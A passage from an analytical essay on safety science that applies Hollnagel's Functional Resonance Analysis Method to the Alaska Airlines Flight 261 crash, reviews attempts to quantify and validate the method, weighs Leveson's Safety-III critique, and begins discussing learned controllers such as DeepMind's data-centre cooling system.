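| Manufacturer, 1996: 7,200 hours or 30 months, whichever came first | August 1999 |
| Alaska Airlines, 1988: 26 months | December 1999 |
| Alaska Airlines, 1996: 30 months | April 2000 |

The schedule in force did not require a check before the aircraft crashed in January 2000, but any of the other three would have. The airline had kept the manufacturer's limit of 30 months but not its limit on flight hours, and its aircraft flew enough to reach the hour limit first. An earlier check could still have given a wrong reading, but an error of 0.005 inch matters only when the gap is close to the limit, and by late 1999 the nut was probably worn far beyond it.

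More frequent greasing might have helped less than the intervals suggest. Two lapses by different mechanics may be independent, but a plugged passage would keep grease from the threads every time. Greasing more often would mainly have given mechanics more chances to notice a blockage, which the San Francisco mechanic said he would feel through the grease gun. So the accident could have resulted from normal variations adding up or from one plugged passage that made every greasing fail, and the diagram of functions would look the same in both cases.

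### Step 4: monitor and manage the variability

Hollnagel's 2018 guide has little on the last step, which he considered beyond the basics of the method. According to the introduction on the FRAM website, the aim of this step is to monitor how resonance develops, so that managers can dampen variability that may lead to bad outcomes and amplify variability that may lead to good ones.

Monitoring would have been difficult in this case. Until July 2000, airlines did not have to record an end-play reading that fell within the limits. A jackscrew's end play could grow from 0.015 to 0.035 inch between two checks and pass both, and the engineers might have had no numbers to show how fast the jackscrew was wearing. Here too, the lack of a reported problem was taken as a good sign. The NTSB later recommended setting the intervals between checks from actual wear data, which requires keeping the readings.

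To dampen variability, the airline could have limited both intervals by flight hours, and after the crash it did limit the greasing interval to 650 hours. The NTSB also recommended a larger access panel. This fits Hollnagel's approach particularly well, because it makes thorough greasing easier instead of just requiring it. To amplify good variability, a manager might have asked the Oakland mechanic to show others how he did the job.

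The NTSB also recommended a fail-safe device, if one was practicable, that would prevent a catastrophe even if the nut lost all its threads, and it wanted regulators to stop certifying stabilizer systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. These measures would protect passengers whether the greasing was good or bad, so they do not require anyone to understand how mechanics' work varies.

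### Normal variation or a failed part?

Much of the case fits Hollnagel's theory. The FAA wrote that airlines normally adjust maintenance intervals to their operations and that nobody considered Alaska's extensions unusual. The FAA had approved them. Mechanics did the greasing more or less as they always had. Each of these things happened for years on aircraft that landed safely.

But the accident also has a simple mechanical explanation. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the nut's threads failed, having worn too far because the airline had not lubricated the jackscrew enough. Unlike the urgent-drug example, in which six small delays could harm a patient although no step had failed, this accident involved a part that had lost nine-tenths of its thickness. Perrow would probably have called it a preventable component failure, not a system accident.

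A defender of FRAM could reply that the worn nut was the result of variations that began elsewhere. That explains well why the nut wore out, but it is less helpful in explaining why a worn nut killed everyone on board. The nut had two sets of threads so that one could hold if the other broke, but the two wore down together, and the failure of one led to the failure of the other. Hollnagel's diagram can include this problem under the function that limits the stabilizer's movement, but an analyst needs ordinary engineering knowledge to see that the backup would not work.

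Woltjer and Hollnagel also went beyond normal performance, listing "inadequate maintenance" and "negligent safety culture" among the sources of variability that can resonate. Both phrases are judgments that something was done badly. If negligence counts as variability, the theory can cover almost any accident, but it no longer shows that accidents happen without anyone failing.

FRAM also doesn't show which variations mattered. In the winter of 1997–98, Alaska Airlines switched to a new type of grease. Two signature blocks on the change request were empty and crossed out by hand, and McDonnell Douglas had not finished testing the grease. After laboratory tests, the NTSB ruled out the new grease as a reason for the wear. But an analyst with only a FRAM diagram could easily have blamed it, because the diagram would show a change in a resource that the lubrication depended on.

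Investigators also didn't need FRAM to see that several factors had combined. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* blamed poor lubrication and the long interval between end-play checks. The pilots' union, ALPA, blamed a "systemic failure" that had allowed unreasonable inspection intervals without regard to how fast the threads wore. Boeing was responsible for the design and ALPA represented the crew, so both had interests to protect, but the NTSB also named the lubrication and end-play check intervals as contributing factors.

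FRAM would probably have been most useful before the accident, in the spring and summer of 1996. An analyst who drew lubrication and end-play checking as two functions, each with its own interval, would have had to ask what had been assumed about each job when planning the other. Someone at the airline could have asked this without a diagram, but nobody in the approval process was assigned to do so.

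## Can the method be quantified, and how well has it been tested?

A FRAM diagram doesn't show which variations matter most, so researchers have tried attaching numbers to its functions and couplings. In *Framing the FRAM*, a 2020 review of research on the method, Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues traced the first attempt to Macchi's 2011 safety assessment of a German system that warns when aircraft fly too low. Macchi scored how much each function's output varied and gave each coupling a coefficient for how far it dampened or amplified the variation.

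### Scores and simulated runs

In an invented example of how such scoring can work, an analyst scores the timing of a blood sample as 1 if it is on time, 2 if it is too early and 3 if it is too late, and its precision as 1 (precise), 2 (acceptable) or 3 (imprecise). The analyst multiplies the two scores, so a late but acceptable sample gets 6. The analyst might then multiply this by 0.5 if the laboratory has spare staff who can catch up, which gives 3, or by 2 if the laboratory is already behind, which gives 12.

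In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeats this many times with randomly chosen inputs. If samples are always acceptable but arrive late 30% of the time and on time otherwise, the score before applying the laboratory's coefficient will be 6 in about 30% of the runs and 2 in the rest. With dozens of functions, the analyst can look for the couplings that most often score above some limit. Patriarca and others first did this in 2017 for a runway incursion, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. They later applied it to the environmental performance of a sinter plant, which prepares iron ore for a blast furnace.

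The scores depend heavily on how the analyst codes variability. A late, acceptable sample and an early, imprecise one both score 6 on the scale above. Coding "too late" as 4 instead of 3 makes the late sample the greater worry, while coding "imprecise" as 4 makes it the early one, even though nothing about the hospital has changed. A simulation can also miss what FRAM's users are looking for. If the computer draws each function's delay separately, it leaves out shared causes, such as the staff shortage in the earlier example of six small delays, unless the analyst knows about the correlation and puts it in.

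### Probabilities and expert judgment

Another approach turns the FRAM model into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. *Using a Metadata Approach to Extend the Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2024) describes an early link between the FRAM drawing program and software for such networks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an injection is late 5% of the time when the blood sample is on time and 40% of the time when the sample is late. If 30% of samples are late, the chance of a late injection is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%. An investigator can also reason backwards from a late injection to the chance that the sample was late, which is 12/15.5, or about 77%.

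These are proper probabilities, so they avoid the arbitrary scales, but someone has to supply many of them. A function that depends on five others, each of which can be early, on time or late, needs probabilities for 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so an analyst would have to simplify or redraw any feedback in the work.

Researchers often ask experts when data are unavailable. Bellini, Ceravolo and Nesi (2017) turned expert judgments into numbers using fuzzy logic, which lets a delay count as partly "short" and partly "long". They used these numbers to estimate how much variation from one function the next could absorb without varying much more itself. They applied the method to a city's transport system in a flash flood, with and without a network of sensors and connected residents, and found that the network made a marked improvement. They inferred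 this from the experts' judgments, without comparing real floods.

*Envisioning Emergent Behaviors of Socio-Technical Systems Based on Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hirose, 2020) also uses fuzzy logic, together with ratings of working conditions from CREAM, Hollnagel's earlier method. Hirose turned to simulation because studies of how functions work together are usually qualitative, which makes their conclusions hard to confirm. Simulation helps because analysts have to state their assumptions and can see what follows from them, although the assumptions can still be wrong.

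### A kettle with numbers attached

The 2024 article gives the clearest worked example. Hill, who developed the FRAM drawing program, had added a "metadata" feature that lets users attach named values and equations to any function. When a function runs, it passes its values through the couplings to later functions, which can use them in their own equations.

The article's example is making tea. The function "to boil water" receives the amount of water, the power of the kettle, the heating time and the starting temperature from other functions. It then calculates:

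final temperature = starting temperature + (power × time) / (mass × 4.184)

The constant 4.184 is the number of joules needed to warm a gram of water by one degree Celsius. With 1,000 grams of water at 20°C and a 1,000-watt kettle that runs for 300 seconds, the result is 91.7°C. The next function takes this temperature and the stewing time, and rates the tea as weak, good or strong. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

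| Water | Stewing time | Water temperature | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 g | 3 minutes | 91.7°C | Good |
| 2,000 g | 3 minutes | 55.9°C | Weak |
| 1,000 g | 7 minutes | 91.7°C | Strong |

The user can also let the starting temperature vary at random and run the model repeatedly. One of the article's options is a bell curve with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 10°C. The article found that the water has to start at about 19°C to make good tea in the time allowed. On that bell curve, it would be warm enough in about 54% of runs. If the analyst had chosen a standard deviation of 2°C, the figure would be about 69%. The wider curve also produces impossible results. In about a fifth of runs the water would start above 28°C, and the equation would heat it past 100°C. (The article sets questions about the physics aside.)

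In this example, the numbers come from physics and the label on the kettle. No such equation exists for how a late handover affects a nurse's accuracy, so the user has to invent one or estimate it from records. Hollnagel's complaint about "illusory precision" in the older methods applies equally to a FRAM model whose equations are guesses.

The program now also includes an automatic check, based on Hollnagel's FRAM Model Interpreter, which runs the functions in turn and flags any that would never start because they depend on each other. The check is useful, but a model that passes it can still misrepresent the ward.

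In one of the article's cases, researchers modelled a Formula 1 pit stop according to the rules and predicted an average of about 2.5 seconds, but real teams had done it in as little as 1.8. Videos showed that the fastest crews started each step before the previous one had finished, for example by releasing the car while still tightening the wheel nuts. A car later broke the leg of a man at the front jack who had no time to get out of the way. New rules followed, and times went back towards 2.5 seconds. The article treats the accident as confirming the analysis. The accident does show that the shortcuts were dangerous, but the researchers found them by watching the videos, after the gap between predicted and actual times gave them a reason to look.

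### What the published studies cover

Patriarca and colleagues searched for everything published in English on FRAM up to August 2019. They found 1,760 items and, after removing duplicates and works that only mentioned the method, kept 193. About 11% of these were purely theoretical. Aviation was by far the most common field, and health care and industrial plants were also studied often. The number of studies of past accidents stayed roughly constant each year, while studies of current or planned work increased steadily, with most appearing from 2016 onwards.

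The 193 documents had 355 authors, but 13 of them wrote or co-wrote 80 of the documents. The reviewers also belonged to the FRAM research community. Hollnagel co-authored the review, and four of the six researchers who conducted it had made substantial use of FRAM in their doctoral theses. These ties don't make their counts wrong, and they were candid about several weaknesses. For example, they noted that studies of past accidents very often relied on official reports instead of a full study of the work. If the official investigators had looked only for failures, a FRAM analyst working from their report would find little normal variation in it.

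### Would two analysts draw the same model?

If two teams studied the same ward and drew very different models, at least one model would be a poor guide to what might go wrong there. Percentage agreement can make such models look similar because it counts the couplings that neither team drew. In a model with n functions, each output could connect to any of five aspects of every other function, which gives 5n(n − 1) possible couplings, or 450 for ten functions. If each team draws 20 couplings and they have 10 in common, they agree on 430 of the 450 possibilities, or about 96%, but 420 of those are couplings that neither drew. Of the 30 couplings that at least one team drew, only a third appear in both models.

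Statisticians deal with this by using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The two analysts above would score about 0.48.

Saurin and Patriarca (2020), in *A taxonomy of interactions in socio-technical systems*, reported a kappa of about 0.90, but for a much easier task. They devised nine criteria for labelling the couplings in a FRAM model, such as how long an output waits before someone uses it and how visible it is. They tested the labels on a university course and a forging operation. They then asked seven researchers with experience of FRAM to label two couplings in a model of someone withdrawing cash, and to rate how understandable and helpful each criterion was. The result suggests that people can label a given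 coupling consistently, but it doesn't show that they would find the same couplings, or even the same functions, if they built the model themselves.

There is some reason to doubt that different users of FRAM would reach the same answer. Farooqi, Ryan and Cobb (2021), in *Using expert perspectives to explore factors affecting choice of methods*, asked two focus groups, with 18 safety experts in total, 13 of whom already knew FRAM, to work out how variations might combine during maintenance on a railway line. Participants in both groups used various strategies to find the combinations. Different strategies can lead to the same answer, but because the method leaves so much to its user, someone should test whether they do.

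### Does FRAM give a richer description?

The best-supported claim for FRAM is that it helps people understand work and how its parts depend on one another. Patriarca and colleagues cite two health-care studies, one of them about surgical materials left in a patient's abdomen, in which FRAM did this better than root cause analysis. Several other hospital studies used FRAM to find differences between work-as-imagined (how procedures and managers describe a job) and work-as-done (how people carry it out).

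But it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from FRAM. More than half of the studies in the review used three or more sources of information, such as interviews, observation and written procedures. Anyone who spends weeks watching nurses and talking to them will probably produce a richer account than someone who reads an incident report, whichever method they use. A fair comparison would give two teams the same access and the same number of hours, then have people who know the ward judge the results without knowing which method each team used.

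### Does it find hazards that other methods miss?

The evidence comparing FRAM with other methods is thinner. In a maritime safety assessment that Patriarca and colleagues describe, participants used both FRAM and fault trees. With FRAM they identified organisational hazards, and ways of controlling them, that they could not identify from the fault tree alone. In a manufacturing comparison, FRAM and a standard method that lists how each component can fail revealed different aspects of safety, so the researchers suggested using both. Another study briefly compared FRAM with several other approaches to errors in blood transfusion, and none stood out.

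The older methods may also be better than their critics suggest. Underwood (2013), in *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, analysed a British train derailment at Grayrigg with three methods: one based on the Swiss cheese model, Leveson's STAMP, and AcciMap, which maps decisions at different levels from government down to the people doing the work. He concluded that the Swiss cheese method could also support a systemic analysis. The study did not test FRAM, but it weakens the assumption that an investigator needs a new kind of model to see the whole system.

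An analyst can easily connect almost everything to everything else in a FRAM model. An analyst who does this will rarely miss a real danger but will raise many false alarms, so a longer list of hazards is not necessarily better. A researcher could test the analyst's predictions by deliberately disturbing one function, for example in a simulator, and seeing which others change. Suppose the analyst expected 18 of 20 functions to change and the other two to stay the same, but only 16 of the 18 changed, and so did the other two. The analyst was right 80% of the time, but predicting that every function would change would have been right 90% of the time. A test of FRAM therefore has to include plenty of functions that the analyst expects to stay the same.

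### Does it prevent accidents?

Nothing in the review by Patriarca and colleagues shows that using the method improves safety. They recorded details such as how each study gathered its data, the size of its model, the software it used and whether a company took part. They did not record whether anyone made changes because of the analysis or whether fewer people were hurt afterwards. The review covers studies only up to 2019, so it can't show what later ones found.

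It would be hard to tell from a single workplace whether a FRAM analysis reduces errors. Suppose a hospital averages four serious drug errors a year, redesigns its procedure after a FRAM analysis, and has two the following year. If the errors occur independently, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer that year even if the redesign had done nothing. If ten such hospitals together went from 40 errors a year to 20, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would also have to compare these hospitals with others that had put as much effort into another method, since any close look at a procedure may improve it.

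Researchers could start by measuring events that are more common than accidents. In the Danish case described earlier, they could count how often an unexpected finding on a scan reached a doctor who acted on it, before and after the hospital changed its headings.

### Time and uptake

Patriarca and colleagues call FRAM resource-intensive but don't give a figure in hours. Analysts need access to the people who do the work, and they have no rule for deciding when the model has enough detail. The work also grows faster than the model, because ten functions have 450 possible couplings and thirty have 4,350. Analysts don't check each coupling separately, but they have to decide which ones to examine. Researchers who compared FRAM with fault trees in a maritime setting found that FRAM took more effort, but they doubted that a fault tree alone was enough for work that depends so much on people.

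Safety professionals have to weigh this effort against their other work. Underwood interviewed 42 of them and concluded that practitioners had not widely adopted systemic methods. He also found that researchers had explained the systems approach inconsistently and given little guidance on using its methods. Eight years later, Farooqi and colleagues still found a gap between research and practice. Some of their 29 participants called FRAM time-consuming and complex, and some did not understand the ideas behind it. Participants also valued the detailed recommendations it could lead to. Researchers tended to prefer comprehensive methods, while practitioners wanted easy-to-use methods with ready-made categories to guide them.

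Safety professionals also make the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off when they choose a method. An investigator who has to close three incidents by Friday will probably choose a method that can be finished by then.

Better software has helped. According to Patriarca and colleagues, the number of publications using the FRAM drawing program roughly doubled each year after 2014, and about half of the studies they reviewed involved industry in some way. But these figures cover only publications, and a company can help with a research project without ever using the method again. Underwood advised treating systemic methods as one part of an investigator's toolkit, since they may not suit every accident.

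## Does structure still matter, and should variability be constrained?

Hollnagel thought that accidents come from ordinary variation in how people work. If so, the structure of a system (how its parts connect and how much slack they have) might matter less than Perrow believed, and managers should be slower to restrict what people do. Nancy Leveson disagrees with Hollnagel about the restrictions, and some of her arguments are also relevant to Perrow's theory.

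### What Hollnagel kept of Perrow's chart

Hollnagel kept coupling as the vertical axis when he redrew the chart, and his theory depends on it. In a passage Leveson quotes, he describes functional resonance as variations in several functions amplifying each other, with consequences that "may spread to affect other functions". They can spread only where one function depends on another, and they spread more easily where there is little slack. If a blood sample reaches the laboratory twenty minutes late but nobody needs the result until the afternoon, the delay doesn't affect later work.

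The bigger change was to the other axis, complexity. Haavik points out that Perrow treated complexity as a fairly fixed property of a system, so he could plot it on a scale. Hollnagel's intractability depends partly on what people know. Haavik adds that complexity can also rise suddenly when something breaks. He draws on a study of baboons, which have only their bodies and social skills to keep their groups in order, while people also have timetables, forms and computers. When a hospital's electronic records go down, its staff are in a position a little closer to the baboons', because they have to get that information from one another.

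FRAM allows for this kind of change because only some of a model's potential couplings are active in any one scenario. Hollnagel therefore kept half of Perrow's structural account and made the rest changeable.

### Why some systems and not others?

A defender of Perrow could object that performance varies in every system. Post office clerks adjust their work just as reactor operators do, so adjustment alone cannot explain why only the reactor can melt down. On this argument, only structure can explain the difference.

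Hollnagel could reply that although variation exists in every workplace, some have more of it, or more of it at the same time. In the earlier example of six small delays, correlation between the steps made harm 13 times as likely. But that correlation could come from a shared staff shortage, which is much like one of Perrow's common-mode connections. Slack matters too. If that patient could safely wait ten minutes instead of six, the chance of harm would fall from 9.5% to about 1.5% without anyone working differently.

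Leveson and colleagues argued that risk depends on the hazard as well as on structure, and that Perrow had left the hazard out. Perrow listed the transformation of materials as a mark of high-risk systems. Bakeries also transform materials, and he explained their safety by saying that their interactions were linear. Leveson's group replied that a bakery with complex interactions would still be very unlikely to explode, because baking releases little energy, and that it would release no poison.

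The two theories also explain different things. Differences in structure help explain why an accident happened at one plant and not at another. They can't explain why it happened on Tuesday rather than Monday if the plant's structure was the same on both days. To explain the timing, an investigator has to find out what varied. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful to a regulator choosing between two reactor designs, and Hollnagel's to a manager running tomorrow's shift.

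### Can people adapt in a tightly coupled system?

Perrow thought that structure also limits how well people can adapt. In Haavik's summary of the argument, tight coupling calls for central control, because the steps must follow a fixed order and trouble spreads quickly. Complex interactions call for decentralised control, because the people on the spot need freedom to work out what is happening. Perrow believed that an organisation could not have both kinds of control at once, and so could not manage a complex, tightly coupled system safely in the long run.

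Another group of researchers disagreed. They studied what they called high reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few accidents. They concluded that managers can set the premises for decisions centrally and leave the decisions to staff. Resilience engineers are similarly confident that people can adapt. One critic whom Haavik quotes found it hard to see what resilience engineering had added, since the earlier researchers had already studied why things go right.

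Leveson and colleagues doubted that these organisations were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers had many ways to delay or divert aircraft, especially in peacetime, when the researchers studied them. If this is right, designers had already loosened the coupling, which gave people room to adapt, so these organisations are not examples of adaptable people overcoming tight coupling.

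This reply also weakens Perrow's pessimism, because it means engineers can often choose how tightly to couple a system. They sometimes choose tight coupling because it tends to be more efficient. Perrow wrote that someone should test his scheme on systems he had not examined, using more rigorous concepts. Researchers could compare different designs within one industry, rating the coupling of each before looking at its accident record. If they also measured how much the work varied, they could see whether coupling or variability better predicted accidents.

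### Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III

Leveson's main quarrel with Hollnagel is over what to do about accidents. In a book published in 2014, he contrasted Safety-I, which he presented as the prevailing way to manage safety, with Safety-II, his proposal to manage it by supporting what goes right. Leveson attacked both ideas in her 2020 paper and returned to them in a later paper on health care. She calls her alternative Safety-III, though parts of it go back about 70 years in American aerospace and defence. This table condenses her comparison, in which the descriptions of Safety-I and Safety-II are Hollnagel's:

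| | Safety-I | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right | No losses that the people concerned find unacceptable |
| **Management** | Respond to accidents and unacceptable risks | Keep trying to anticipate events | Prevent hazards, and learn from the accidents that still happen |
| **Source of accidents** | Failures and malfunctions | The same everyday work that produces success | Inadequate control of hazards |
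| **People** | Mainly a liability | A source of flexibility | Flexible if the design allows it |
| **Variability** | Harmful, so prevent it | Inevitable and useful, so manage it | Design the system so that it does no harm |

Safety-III rests on STAMP, Leveson's accident model. In STAMP, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Designers set constraints on behaviour to keep the system out of that state, and controllers enforce them. A controller can be a pilot, a computer program, a manager or a regulator. It acts on the process below it, receives feedback, and relies on a model of the process's state. Many accidents happen because the controller's model is wrong, and this can happen without anything breaking. In one of Leveson's examples, a spacecraft's software registered a landing too early and shut off the descent engines.

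Leveson uses a hospital case to show how the model changes an investigation. The hospital had introduced a new kind of operation for which patients needed a certain drug beforehand, and a nurse did not give it. She had never given it before similar operations, leaving it out had never done any harm, and nobody had told her that this operation was different. Everyone thought someone else was giving the drug. The doctor was also confused about who was responsible, the electronic record did not specify who was, and the usual handoff between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug.

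An investigator looking for a chain of events could stop at the nurse's omission. With STAMP, the investigator would ask which controller was supposed to make sure that no such operation began without the drug, and how that person would have known it was missing. The hospital had no good answer to either question. The same thing happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's methods and found problems with procedures, communication, the record system and the way the hospital managed change.

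STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, works backwards from a hazard to the situations that could produce it, so analysts don't need a complete description of how people do their jobs. It works only for hazards that someone has thought of, but in a hospital or an airline these are usually fewer than the ways people work, and they change less.

### Does Safety-I exist?

Leveson first objects that Hollnagel argues against a view engineers don't hold. She wrote that in 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee and prevent everything. Engineers use the phrase "unknown unknowns" for what they expect to miss. Safety work also starts before accidents happen. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection, and aircraft designers look for hazards before an aircraft flies.

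Leveson is right that "reactive" describes this work poorly. Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I includes responding to unacceptable risks, which means acting before anything has happened. Haavik notes that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the label Safety-I. He wrote in 2021 that the debate lacked willing opponents, although Leveson's first paper in it had come out the year before.

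But Leveson's papers also support part of Hollnagel's description. Leveson agreed that most safety engineers explain accidents as chains of failures, and considered this a serious weakness. She had heard of a fault tree analysis for one aircraft's electronics that ran to more than 2,000 pages. Analysts for the Space Shuttle listed 40,000 critical items whose failure could lead to a serious loss, but left out the design errors and management decisions that she blamed for the loss of two shuttles.

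Leveson also allowed that Hollnagel's account of Safety-I might fit workplace safety, and she thought that both workplaces and hospitals had focused too much on workers' behaviour. So Safety-I is a caricature of how engineers design aircraft, but it may be closer to how nurses and factory workers experience safety management. Hollnagel's position was at times milder than his contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II suggests, since he accepted the older approach for technical components and many adverse events.

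Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about accident records. Hollnagel argued that managers who study normal work have less need of incident databases, which can run to several hundred thousand reports. Leveson replied that the American database of aviation accidents had only 1,574 reports for 2019. This doesn't quite answer his point, because her figure covers one year and mostly accidents, while he was writing about incidents. Her better evidence is a scheme begun in 1976, in which pilots and controllers voluntarily report hazardous events. Their reports have led to cockpit design changes that reduce similar errors. Some also describe how people normally work, so information about hazardous events and about normal work is harder to separate than either writer suggests.

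### Do success and failure have the same causes?

Leveson's second objection is that success and failure do not always have the same causes. Her clearest counterexample is a car's brakes, which stop the car because they work as designed and fail to stop it when they don't. Hollnagel can accept this example because he makes an exception for technical components.

People are a harder case. Leveson argued that different outcomes must have different explanations, but the difference need not lie in what the person did, as with the nurse's late infusion check. Leveson herself noted that an inattentive driver may avoid a crash because nobody is in front.

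Investigators therefore need to know both what people usually do and what was different this time. In the case of the missing drug, an investigator would need to know that the nurse left out a required drug to explain why the patient came to harm, and might also need to know her usual practice to understand why the omission had seemed normal.

The practical disagreement is about how much anyone can learn from success. Leveson sees no reason to investigate why brakes usually work or pilots usually respond correctly, because people designed the brakes and trained the pilots. Her argument is more convincing for brakes than for nurses, since managers often don't know how nurses have adapted their work. She also warns that success makes people overconfident. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how operators worked led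 to a massive overdose.

A calculation supports her warning. If a shortcut causes harm once in 100 uses on average, and the uses are independent, there is about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) that people will use it 300 times without harm. If many departments have such shortcuts, some will have spotless records despite using a dangerous shortcut. Counting good outcomes would not reveal the danger, but an observer might notice that a colleague often has to step in at the last moment.

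According to Haavik, Hollnagel argues for studying success because successes are far more common than accidents. Haavik warned that describing so much normal work would take great effort and better methods. He also mentioned a published criticism that once someone sets boundaries for success, Safety-II turns back into Safety-I. This is true of measures based on counting. If a ward defines a correct infusion and gives 980 out of 1,000 correctly, it gives 20 incorrectly, so the manager conveys the same information by reporting either number. Safety-II is different only if the manager also looks at how staff got the 980 right.

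### Should designers constrain variability?

Hollnagel wrote that managers cannot prevent failures by constraining how people work, because they would lose good results too. Leveson called this an overgeneralisation and gave the example of requiring pilots to lock the cockpit door to keep attackers out. On a Germanwings flight, a co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson still thinks locking the door is right, because such cases are much less likely than an attack.

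Her first choice is to design a hazard out of the system, her second is to make it rarer, and her last is to limit the damage. For example, hospital staff can mistakenly connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine. If the connectors don't fit each other, nobody can make this mistake. A rule telling staff to check the tubes only makes the mistake less likely, though hospitals may be tempted to rely on such a rule because universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient.

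This order of preference fits Hollnagel's efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. A connector that won't fit the wrong tube adds no time to a task, but a checklist does. Leveson reports that, to keep up with the work, doctors and nurses in American outpatient surgery often skip checklists, pauses before procedures and other safeguards. A manager who adds such safeguards without allowing time for them may get little protection.

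A constraint can also stop people from doing the right thing. When an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw, its software blocked the pilots from using reverse thrust because it had wrongly registered the aircraft as still in the air. Leveson used the case to show that nobody can always tell which actions to allow. The case is at least as strong an argument against careless constraints as against Hollnagel's advice to dampen harmful variation and amplify useful variation.

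A hospital faces the same choice when its prescribing software detects an unusually high dose. In an invented example, the software flags 1,000 orders, of which 50 are typing errors and 950 are deliberate. If a fifth of the errors would harm someone, doing nothing harms 10 patients. Blocking every flagged order prevents that harm but delays treatment for the other 950 patients. If the delay harms one in 100 of them, blocking harms 9.5 patients on average, almost as many as it protects.

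Leveson suggests that software could ask doctors whether they meant an unusual order. If the question takes little time and doctors catch 80% of the errors, two patients are harmed. But if doctors get used to clicking "yes" and catch only 20%, eight are harmed. To choose well, the hospital needs to know how often doctors have good reasons for unusual orders and how they respond to warnings, which are facts about normal work.

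Leveson also accused Hollnagel of expecting operators to save badly designed systems. She argues that people can adapt only if they know there is a hazard, get accurate information in time and have some means of acting on it. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment that the designers had put in the basement, and the operators lost both their instruments and the power they needed to control the reactors.

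Leveson's criticism is only partly fair. In passages she quotes, Hollnagel wrote that groups, managers and organisations also adjust their work, and that people need help to see their resources and foresee the results of their actions. Leveson agreed with this advice but disputed that it was new, calling it ordinary human factors engineering.

### Common ground

Hollnagel suggested combining Safety-I and Safety-II, but not consistently. According to Leveson, his 2014 book ends by recommending both. But in a later book he wrote that efforts to ensure that everything goes well should replace efforts to prevent things from going wrong. Managers who took that literally might stop looking for hazards. Leveson's alarm is easier to understand as a response to this later wording.

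Haavik suggested that safety researchers could get past the dispute by borrowing methods from sociologists who study "articulation work", the often unnoticed work people do to keep things going when something unexpected happens. Such studies would give Hollnagel's followers a better description of success and could show engineers which adjustments a new constraint would block.

Jens Rasmussen, a former colleague of Hollnagel's on whose work both schools draw, proposed in 1987 that designers should let operators explore, as long as they can see their errors immediately and reverse them. This principle suits both schools. The "undo" button in a word processor, for example, lets a writer try a change and reverse it if it doesn't work. Leveson builds on this idea when she asks designers to make variability safe instead of trying to eliminate it.

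### Facts, words and kinds of system

Some of the dispute is about words. Hollnagel calls functional resonance "nonlinear" because its effects can be out of proportion to their causes, while Leveson calls it "linear" because one event still follows another, and both can be right. Leveson also thinks "approximate adjustment" sounds like feedback control, in which a controller compares the actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. The two ideas largely overlap, though Hollnagel puts more stress on people lacking the time or information to make the correction exact.

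Other disagreements are factual, and researchers could check them. Leveson, who developed STAMP's tools, says that evaluations have shown them to be much more powerful than the older ones. She also doubts that FRAM can handle complex systems and compares it to SADT, a notation from the 1960s that shows a process as linked boxes. But she has never used FRAM, and she wrote that she could find no published example for a complex real system, although Woltjer and Hollnagel had published their FRAM analysis of Flight 261 in 2007. Independent teams could apply STPA and FRAM to the same system and compare the hazards they find. They could also measure whether a new constraint prevents more harm than it causes.

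Leveson's prescription is most plausible when designers can name a dangerous state in advance and people rarely have a good reason to enter it. Nobody benefits from connecting a feeding tube to a drug line, so the connectors should make it impossible. Hollnagel's is most plausible when the right action depends on details that nobody can list beforehand, and when people can notice and correct a mistake. An emergency doctor deciding whom to see next needs freedom to use judgment, and can change the order if a waiting patient gets worse.

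In some systems, nobody can list all the possible surprises, and harm happens too fast to reverse. Designers can't write constraints for dangers they haven't foreseen, and operators have no time to adapt. For these systems, the most convincing advice is still Perrow's, which is to add slack, reduce the harm the system can do, or not build it.

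## Is a learned controller intractable, and does it make the same trade-offs?

Hollnagel's theory depends on a contrast between people and machines. In 2008, he wrote that engineers design machines to give "near constant performance" until they fail and need replacing, whereas human performance can never be constant. In his 2009 book, he wrote that machines make the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off only if their designers build it in, and that even then it is "algorithmic rather than heuristic", meaning that it follows a fixed rule instead of judgment. For example, a washing machine on its quick setting shortens every wash by the same amount, while a person in a hurry decides how long to wash the shirts based on how dirty they are.

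A learned controller challenges both assumptions because its designers may have to watch it work to find out how much its performance varies and where it saves effort.

FRAM treats technology as stable by default, but Hollnagel added in the 2018 guide that a machine's inner workings can be so complicated that nobody really knows how it functions, and that this is clearly true of software. In the slides *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) noted that automation relies on software that is often unreliable even when only moderately complex.

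### A controller for one physical process

In 2018, DeepMind, Google's AI company, described a learned controller that was running the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how much energy different settings would use. Among the settings that met a list of safety constraints, it then chose those predicted to use the least energy. A separate local control system checked these settings before applying them, and the operators could take over at any time.

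This controller nearly meets Hollnagel's conditions for a tractable system. Engineers understand how cooling works, even if they can't say why a network ranked one setting above another. The settings and limits make a manageable list. The local checks also restrict the effects of a bad prediction, so an analyst can describe the worst cases without describing the networks.

The owner decides whether the controller keeps changing. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered more data. Freezing the controller at the start would have made it easier to describe but would probably have reduced the savings.

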